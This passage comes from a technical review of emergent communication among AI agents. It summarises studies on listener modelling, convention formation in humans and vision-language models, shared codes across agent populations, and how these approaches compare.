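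Three bits would be enough to name six classes, since log₂ 6 is about 2.58. With five bits per message, the listener that heard sounds was right 87% of the time and the one that saw pictures 70%. With ten bits, their accuracy was 82% and 81%, and with 30 bits both reached 83%. Pitzer and Mihai conclude that agents with different senses need longer messages. The five-bit result supports this, but the hearing listener did worse with ten bits than with five, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

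The speakers used similar messages for different examples of the same class, but individual bits had no fixed meaning. For example, flipping the last bit of the message for "heart" reduced accuracy to chance, even though that bit had the same value in the messages for the other classes. Its effect depended on the rest of the message, so the code wasn't compositional.

The messages also reflected the pitch of the sounds, which varied at random within each class. They did so even when the listener saw only pictures and had no use for pitch, though less strongly than when the listener could hear. The speaker had therefore only partly adapted to its listener's senses.

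Pitzer and Mihai then took a speaker that had trained with a seeing listener and paired it with a hearing listener from another pair. They trained the new pair together and tested the speaker with both listeners during this training.

| Further training (passes through the data) | Accuracy with the original, seeing listener | Accuracy with the new, hearing listener |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 82.5% | 9.2% |
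| 2 | 82.0% | 53.3% |
| 15 | 77.7% | 75.4% |
| 20 | 76.3% | 79.6% |
| 100 | 71.2% | 84.2% |

At first, the new pair did no better than guessing. The agents had trained separately and had different codes, like a speaker and a listener from different runs in ParticleWorld. Different senses can't explain the result, since both agents hear. A fair test of the effect of the senses would also pair the speaker with an unfamiliar listener that sees.

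After 15 passes, the speaker could work with either listener. It may have found one code that suited both or learned to tell them apart. Accuracy with the hearing listener rose sharply after the first exchange of messages, and Pitzer and Mihai suggest that the listener's first reply helps the speaker identify its partner. Swapping the two listeners' first replies would test this. If the speaker then used the wrong code, it must have been relying on the reply.

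Agents can also have the same sense but sort what they see into different categories. Garcia, Clouse and Butler (2022), in *Disentangling Categorization in Multi-agent Emergent Communication*, found that such pairs usually succeeded less often than matched ones, although their codes sometimes scored higher for compositionality. One mismatched pair scored 0.405 for compositionality, compared with 0.360 for two agents with ordinary recognition networks, but the scores varied enough between runs that the difference may not be real. The listener in the mismatched pair was right only about 49% of the time, so any gain in compositionality didn't make up for the mismatch.

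### Shorter messages for a listener who remembers

When people repeatedly describe the same images to each other, their descriptions usually become shorter and more consistent. Psychologists call two partners' temporary agreement on how to describe something a conceptual pact. *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025) reports the same trend when people describe words instead of images.

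*Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to do this through simulated games. A speaker and a listener share four images, and each image is the target five times. At every turn, the speaker produces four descriptions and the listener makes a guess for each. Training favours the shortest description that worked over longer ones and ones that failed.

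Suppose the four descriptions have 12, 9, 7 and 4 words, and the listener misunderstands only the shortest. Training favours the 7-word description because it is the shortest one the listener understands. Later in the game, once the listener has seen a fuller description of the same image, the 4-word version may work too, and training will then favour it. The speaker has no separate listener model, but its input includes all earlier descriptions and guesses.

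The trained speaker then played with people. With photographs, its messages became 41% shorter over a game while the listeners' success rose by 16%. With tangrams, abstract figures made of simple shapes, the messages became 29% shorter and success rose by 27%. By the end, people responded faster to this speaker than to versions that hadn't learned to be brief.

The training signal had to reward both success and brevity. When Vaduguru and colleagues trained a speaker only for success, it was more accurate, but its messages were much longer and grew by a further 7% during a game. When they rewarded only brevity, a simulated listener did little better than chance.

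These results show that a speaker can use shared history to use fewer words, but not how much it responds to the individual listener. The speaker might shorten a description because this listener understood it last time, or because the image has come up before.

### Do large vision-language models adapt to their partners?

Large vision-language models, which process both images and text, receive the whole conversation as input, so they have the information they need to adapt. Two studies from early 2026 reached different conclusions about whether the models use it.

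Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, tested 89 pairs made up of two people, two copies of GPT-5.2, or one of each. In each of four rounds, one partner described 12 baskets so that the other could put them in order. Between two people, accuracy rose by 4.0 percentage points per round. It fell by 5.3 points per round between two copies of GPT-5.2, and by 15.3 when GPT-5.2 described the baskets to a person. In those mixed pairs, the descriptions became shorter about as quickly as they did between people, but they shared fewer and fewer words with the previous round, which would make them harder for the listener to recognise.

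In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026), partners took turns describing ten tangrams. Each pair went through the set five times.

| Pair | Accuracy in the first round | Accuracy in the last round | Words per description in the last round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two people | 81% | 93% | 6 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | 99% | 56 |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% | 70% | 30 |

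The two copies of GPT-5 developed a shared way of describing the figures, but they hardly shortened it. Mixed pairs had more trouble. People mostly compared the figures to familiar things, such as an ice skater, while GPT-5 tended to describe their geometry. When GPT-5 described a figure to a person, it was no more likely to reuse its earlier words after a success than after a failure. In every other combination of speaker and listener, success made reuse more likely.

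Jones and colleagues then told GPT-5 to use comparisons and to shorten its descriptions over time. Its messages to people became as short as those between people, and it reused more words after a success, but mixed pairs remained less accurate than human pairs. The researchers suggest that partners also need similar ways of interpreting the figures. If so, part of the problem is a difference in perception, which shorter messages alone won't fix.

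A follow-up explains much of the disagreement. Zeng, Paige and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication*, gave pairs of GPT-5.2 and pairs of GPT-5.5 the basket task with two sets of instructions. When the instructions only asked for informative but concise messages, both models remained wordy. When the instructions explicitly told them to shorten their descriptions over time, GPT-5.2 used 62.8% fewer words and GPT-5.5 used 75.6% fewer. The instructions also differed in other ways, so the request for brevity may not account for the whole effect. Accuracy was high with both sets of instructions. The models could look back at images from earlier rounds, which the models in the first basket study couldn't, and that may be why their accuracy didn't collapse.

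A model that shortens its messages on request may be following the instruction without taking its partner into account. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by comparing real pairs with artificial ones. Each artificial pair combines rounds from two different real pairs that described the same tangram at about the same stage. Both members of an artificial pair had talked about the figure before, but not with each other. If partners adapt to their shared history, real pairs should share more wording than artificial ones.

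Among people, roughly one in five turns contained shared wording in real pairs, and hardly any did in artificial pairs. For GPT-5, the figures were 97.9% and 98.2%, so two copies of the model shared wording about as often whether or not they had talked to each other.

This is good evidence that overlapping words don't prove adaptation, but weaker evidence that GPT-5 doesn't adapt at all. Its messages were about eight times as long as people's, so nearly all of them contained some shared wording, which left almost no room for real pairs to score higher than artificial ones. A second measure, which tracked how much shared wording the pairs used over time, showed a small difference between real and artificial pairs. The model also had fewer chances to adapt, because each figure came up 1.72 times per session on average, compared with 3.93 for people.

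Models from companies other than OpenAI have this difficulty too. *A Dynamic-Semantics Framework for Grounding Human Referring Expressions in Visual Perceptual Data* (Bingham, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Zhao and Conwell in which five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google failed to form conventions as people do. All of these models are at least several months old, and newer ones may adapt better without explicit instructions.

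## Can agents do without listener models by sharing one code?

A speaker needs a listener model only if listeners differ. If every listener goes to the red landmark after symbol 1, the speaker can send symbol 1 for red without knowing who will receive it. But ParticleWorld's reward doesn't favor any one of the 210 possible codes, so separately trained pairs may learn different ones. Researchers have therefore tried to get agents to share a code by changing how speakers form their messages or which agents train together.

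### Messages that summarise what the speaker sees

In *Learning to Ground Multi-Agent Communication with Autoencoders* (Lin, Huh and colleagues, 2021), agents don't learn from reward which message to send. Each agent has an autoencoder, which consists of two networks. The encoder compresses an input into a short message, and the decoder tries to reconstruct the input from that message. If φ is the agent's numerical summary of what it sees and φ̂(m) is the reconstruction from message m, training minimises

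‖φ − φ̂(m)‖².

The agent broadcasts m to the others. Reward trains how agents act on what they see and hear.

A message that allows a good reconstruction has to carry information about the speaker's view, even before any listener responds to it. This removes the deadlock at the start of training, because there is soon something to learn for a listener that attends to messages. The agents train separately and don't share parameters.

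Lin and colleagues tested this in three games. In the first, two agents each see a photograph and have to tell each other which of ten classes it belongs to. In the second, two agents have to open a red door before a blue one, and in the third, three agents search a grid for a goal.

| How agents choose messages | Photographs (reward) | Doors (reward) | Search (steps needed) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
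| No messages | 0.082 | 0.123 | 169.0 |
| Learned from reward | 0.099 | 0.174 | 184.8 |
| Learned from reward, with extra terms for signalling and listening | 0.142 | 0.729 | 158.0 |
| Autoencoder | 0.348 | 0.984 | 103.5 |

The autoencoder did best in every game, though 0.348 is far from the maximum of 1. When the researchers added a network on top of the autoencoder and trained it with rewards to choose messages, results got worse in two games and stayed about the same in the third.

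However, this method doesn't produce a common code. Lin and colleagues note that their agents need not use the same symbols for the same things. Each agent receives its partners' messages side by side, so it can learn a separate code for each partner. In the speaker-listener task, an autoencoder would give each colour its own symbol. All 210 such codes allow perfect reconstruction, so two speakers could still choose different ones. The method makes a code easier to learn, but a listener still wouldn't know what an unfamiliar speaker's symbols mean.

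### Saying what one would understand

In the obverter technique, a speaker chooses the message that it would itself interpret correctly. Choi, Lazaridou and de Freitas (2018), in *Compositional Obverter Communication Learning From Raw Visual Input*, used it in a game where two agents each see an image of a coloured shape. The speaker describes its image, and the listener decides whether its own image shows the same kind of object.

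Each agent uses one network for both speaking and listening. Given an image and a message, the network outputs the probability that they match. To speak, the agent tests each of five symbols on its own network, adds the one that gives the highest probability to the message, and repeats this until the probability passes a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.95 and the speaker sees a red box. If its network gives "a" a probability of 0.4 and "b" 0.7, it starts with "b". If "bc" then reaches 0.97, it sends "bc".

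Only the listener's network changes after a round, and then the agents swap roles. An agent that has learned to understand its partner's message for a red box becomes more likely to use that message itself, so the two codes can converge. After 6,940 rounds the agents were right 93.1% of the time, but their messages for the same objects still didn't overlap at all. By round 16,760 accuracy was 98.0%, and the overlap was 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1.

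In a sense, the technique still uses a listener model, with the speaker using itself as the model of every listener. Choi and colleagues say explicitly that a speaker can't observe the listener's mind, so it assumes that the listener's mind works like its own. That assumption was reasonable for their two agents, which had the same design and trained together. It would fail with a colour-blind listener, because a speaker that sees colours would understand "red" itself and so keep saying it.

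The original technique also requires immediate feedback on the listener's answer. Bogin, Geva and Berant (2018), in *Emergence of Communication in an Interactive World with Consistent Speakers*, adapted it to a grid world where the listener has to collect, paint or deliver the right number of objects of the right colour. The speaker sends one message at the start, and the reward for completing the task comes only at the end. It scores a possible message by

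−d(h_g, h_u),

where h_g is its encoding of the goal, h_u is its encoding of the message, and d is the distance between them. If the listener does better than expected, training moves the two encodings closer together. Otherwise it moves them apart.

On the hardest set of tasks, two versions of this method succeeded 85% and 93% of the time, compared with 5% for ordinary policy gradient training. A speaker with a fixed random message for each task reached 22% on the hardest set and 100% on the simplest. A listener can evidently learn an arbitrary code if the speaker sticks to it, but memorising the code becomes harder when there are 27 combinations of colour, number and task.

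These speakers learn from how well the listener does, rather than relying only on their own understanding. They also never swap roles with the listener, and role-swapping made the codes converge in the earlier experiment. So the result is good evidence that consistent speakers are easier to learn from, but it doesn't show that different speakers will arrive at the same code.

### Pairs that succeed without agreeing

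Swapping roles doesn't guarantee a common code either, if an agent's way of speaking can differ from its way of listening. Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues (2025), in *Successful Misunderstandings*, studied agents that share nothing except the signal and the reward. The sender sees a red or green light, and the receiver opens or closes a switch. Neither can see what the other sees or does, and they don't know in advance which action suits which light.

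Suppose the switch should be open for red and closed for green. Agent A sends X for red, and agent B opens the switch when it receives X. When B is the sender, it uses X for green, and A closes the switch when it receives X. They succeed every time, even though they use X for different colors. If A received its own X, it would close the switch when it should open it.

Kondylidis and colleagues ran this experiment 1,000 times. Every pair learned to coordinate, but on average, the receiver's action was the one the sender would have chosen in only 49% of episodes. In about 40% of the runs the two agents nearly always agreed on the meaning, and in another 40% they almost never did. When a third agent joined, the average reward fell from 1.00 and was still only 0.80 after another 10,000 episodes. (Rewards are 1 or −1, so 0.80 means that 90% of actions were right.)

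Groups that started with three agents avoided this problem. They reached a reward of 0.99, interpreted signals alike 98% of the time, and recovered when a fourth agent joined. But if two of the three didn't interact at first, the reward was only 0.71 after they were allowed to.

A short argument shows why the third agent matters. Let s be the code an agent uses when speaking and l the code it expects when listening. A and B always succeed if

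s_A = l_B and s_B = l_A,

which allows s_A and s_B to differ. If both also succeed in speaking to C, then s_A = l_C and s_B = l_C, so s_A = s_B. The same holds for any two of the three, so all of them speak alike and each understands its own code. If A and B never meet, they still have to speak alike to reach C, but C can use a different code to speak to them. A and B then fail when they finally talk to each other.

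In *Emergent Linguistic Phenomena in Multi-Agent Communication Games*, Graesser, Cho and Kiela (2019) had found the same threshold with neural networks that describe halves of photographs to each other. Two agents did well together, but an agent paired with a copy of itself did no better than chance (10%). In groups of three to ten, agents did as well with copies of themselves as with others. Larger groups didn't need more practice per agent.

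The misunderstanding can't arise in the speaker-listener task, because the speaker never has to act on a message. It could arise in Simple Reference, where both agents speak and move, and a high reward wouldn't rule it out.

### When larger groups help

The argument for three agents assumes that each listener expects a single code, but a listener can learn several codes if there are more symbols than one code needs. Suppose one speaker uses symbols 1, 2 and 3 for red, green and blue, and another uses 4, 5 and 6. A listener trained with both can go to red after 1 or 4, so neither speaker has a reason to change.

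Michel, Rita and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Populations in Multi-Agent Communication*, show that this is a general weakness of training in groups. If every listener trains with every speaker, the best listener judges that message m refers to object x with probability

p(x) π̄(m | x) / Σ_y p(y) π̄(m | y),

where p(x) is how often x occurs and π̄ is the average of all the speakers' policies. In the example, only the second speaker sends symbol 4, and only for red, so the listener can be certain. Like the two speakers that taught each of Grover and colleagues' listeners, the speakers only have to avoid using the same symbol for different colours.

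To fix this, they pair each speaker with one listener and train that listener only on its own speaker's messages. Speakers still earn reward when other listeners understand them. In the example, a listener trained only on symbols 1, 2 and 3 can't interpret the second speaker's messages, so that speaker now earns more reward by switching to symbol 1 for red.

They compared this with standard training in a ring of 20 speaker-listener pairs, each of which trained only with its neighbours.

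| Game and training | Accuracy with training partners | Accuracy with new partners |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Photographs, standard | 97.1% | 5.4% |
| Photographs, one speaker per listener | 99.8% | 96.2% |
| Lists of attributes, standard | 99.9% | 7.8% |
| Lists of attributes, one speaker per listener | 99.8% | 40.4% |

The improvement is very large for photographs but less reliable for attributes, where accuracy varied widely between pairings (a standard deviation of 29 points). The new partners had never trained together, but a chain of neighbours connected them. The agents had learned to understand one another without using identical messages. Even in the photograph game, where they did well, messages from speakers that hadn't trained together had an average similarity of only 0.37 out of 1.

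Group size also made a difference when each listener learned from only one speaker. Groups of 20 then scored about 10 points higher for compositionality than groups of 5, whereas with standard training, groups of 3 and 20 scored about the same.

Differences between agents can have a similar effect. Rita, Strub and colleagues (2022), in *On the role of population heterogeneity in emergent communication*, found no benefit from larger groups when all agents learned at the same speed. When the speeds varied, increasing the group from 2 speakers and 2 listeners to 20 of each raised compositionality by 22% on average and made the speakers' messages more alike. A fast learner can adapt to almost any unambiguous code as a listener, while a slow one pushes speakers towards a code that is easy to learn. But the larger groups still did worse than the best groups of two speakers and two listeners, whose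 learning speeds the researchers had tuned.

In *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication*, every agent both speaks and listens, using the same learned representations for both. Listeners also learn to imitate the symbol they have just heard. With photographs of faces, imitation raised the probability that two agents would use the same symbol from 68% to 83%. It helped much less when agents had fixed roles (14% to 19%), so imitation doesn't replace having each agent both speak and listen.

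The method also worked in much larger groups. With another collection of images, 1,000 agents succeeded 95.9% of the time and agreed on symbols 92.0% of the time, after each agent had practiced as much as one in a group of ten. A newcomer needed about 10,000 interactions to understand the code of a group trained without imitation, but fewer than 5,000 to understand the most uniform codes. These agents send only one symbol at a time, so the experiment doesn't show whether large groups would also agree on longer messages.

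### Listeners trained elsewhere

A group of 1,000 agents can still be unintelligible to another group. Graesser and colleagues trained two communities of ten separately, then let some agents from each talk to agents from the other. After 200,000 further plays, agents that had never met succeeded 65.6% of the time when these contacts were twice as frequent as conversations within the communities, and 52.4% when they were half as frequent. If one community was larger, its code tended to replace the other's. So groups can merge their codes, but only with a lot of further training.

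Another approach is to give separately trained agents a reason to choose the same code. Suppose the target is red 60% of the time, green 30% and blue 10%, and that sending symbols 1, 2 and 3 takes 1, 2 and 3 units of energy. Using them for red, green and blue, in that order, takes 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.5 units on average, less than any other assignment. *Quasi-Equivalence Discovery for Zero-Shot Emergent Communication* (2021) uses such differences in energy and frequency to let independently trained agents coordinate the first time they meet. The standard speaker-listener task has no such differences, and even where they exist, they may not be enough. In a difficult task in *Exploring Zero-Shot Emergent Communication in Embodied Multi-Agent Populations* (2020), penalizing energy use made agents that had not trained together only slightly more successful.

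Agents can also agree on a code after they meet. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) trains agents to establish a new code with a stranger within one episode, and reports better communication with strangers. Agreeing on a code this way requires some feedback between the partners, which the standard speaker doesn't get.

### A common code or a listener model?

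Agents can share a common code only if someone can influence how listeners are trained. Modeling listeners instead requires earlier observations of each one. The better choice depends on how many listeners know the common code and how well the speaker can identify those that don't.

Suppose there are three landmarks and a fraction f of listeners use the common code, while the rest use random codes with one symbol per landmark. A speaker that always uses the common code is right with probability

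f + (1 − f)/3.

This has the same form as the earlier result for a speaker that identifies its listener's code with probability q, so the common code is better when f is greater than q. If 80% of listeners use the common code, the speaker is right 87% of the time, compared with at most 67% for a speaker that relies on one recorded episode of its listener (q = 0.5).

A speaker could also use the common code with listeners that know it and a listener model with the others. With the same figures, it would be right 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.67 = 93% of the time, provided it can tell which listeners know the code.

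Combining the two also makes sense when listeners share a language but know different parts of it. *Few-shot Language Coordination by Modeling Theory of Mind* (2021) creates such listeners by training the same network on different data, and its speaker has to judge what each one understands. In *Speaking the Language of Your Listener* (2023), listeners do well in the domain they trained on and close to chance in others. The speaker therefore uses a simulated listener to adapt what it says. The simulation predicted listeners' correct choices better than their mistakes, which is a drawback because the speaker most needs the prediction when the listener is about to misunderstand.

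No published study appears to have directly compared a common code with a listener model. The existing figures don't show which works better, because they come from different games. Embeddings recovered about a quarter of the reward that Grover and colleagues' speaker lost with new listeners, while the improvement from 5.4% to 96.2% comes from a game whose new partners belonged to the same group. A fair comparison would give both methods the same amount of training and test them both on listeners from the speaker's own group and on listeners trained elsewhere. It would also have to count the episodes needed to observe each new listener, since a speaker could use those episodes to practise with the listener instead.
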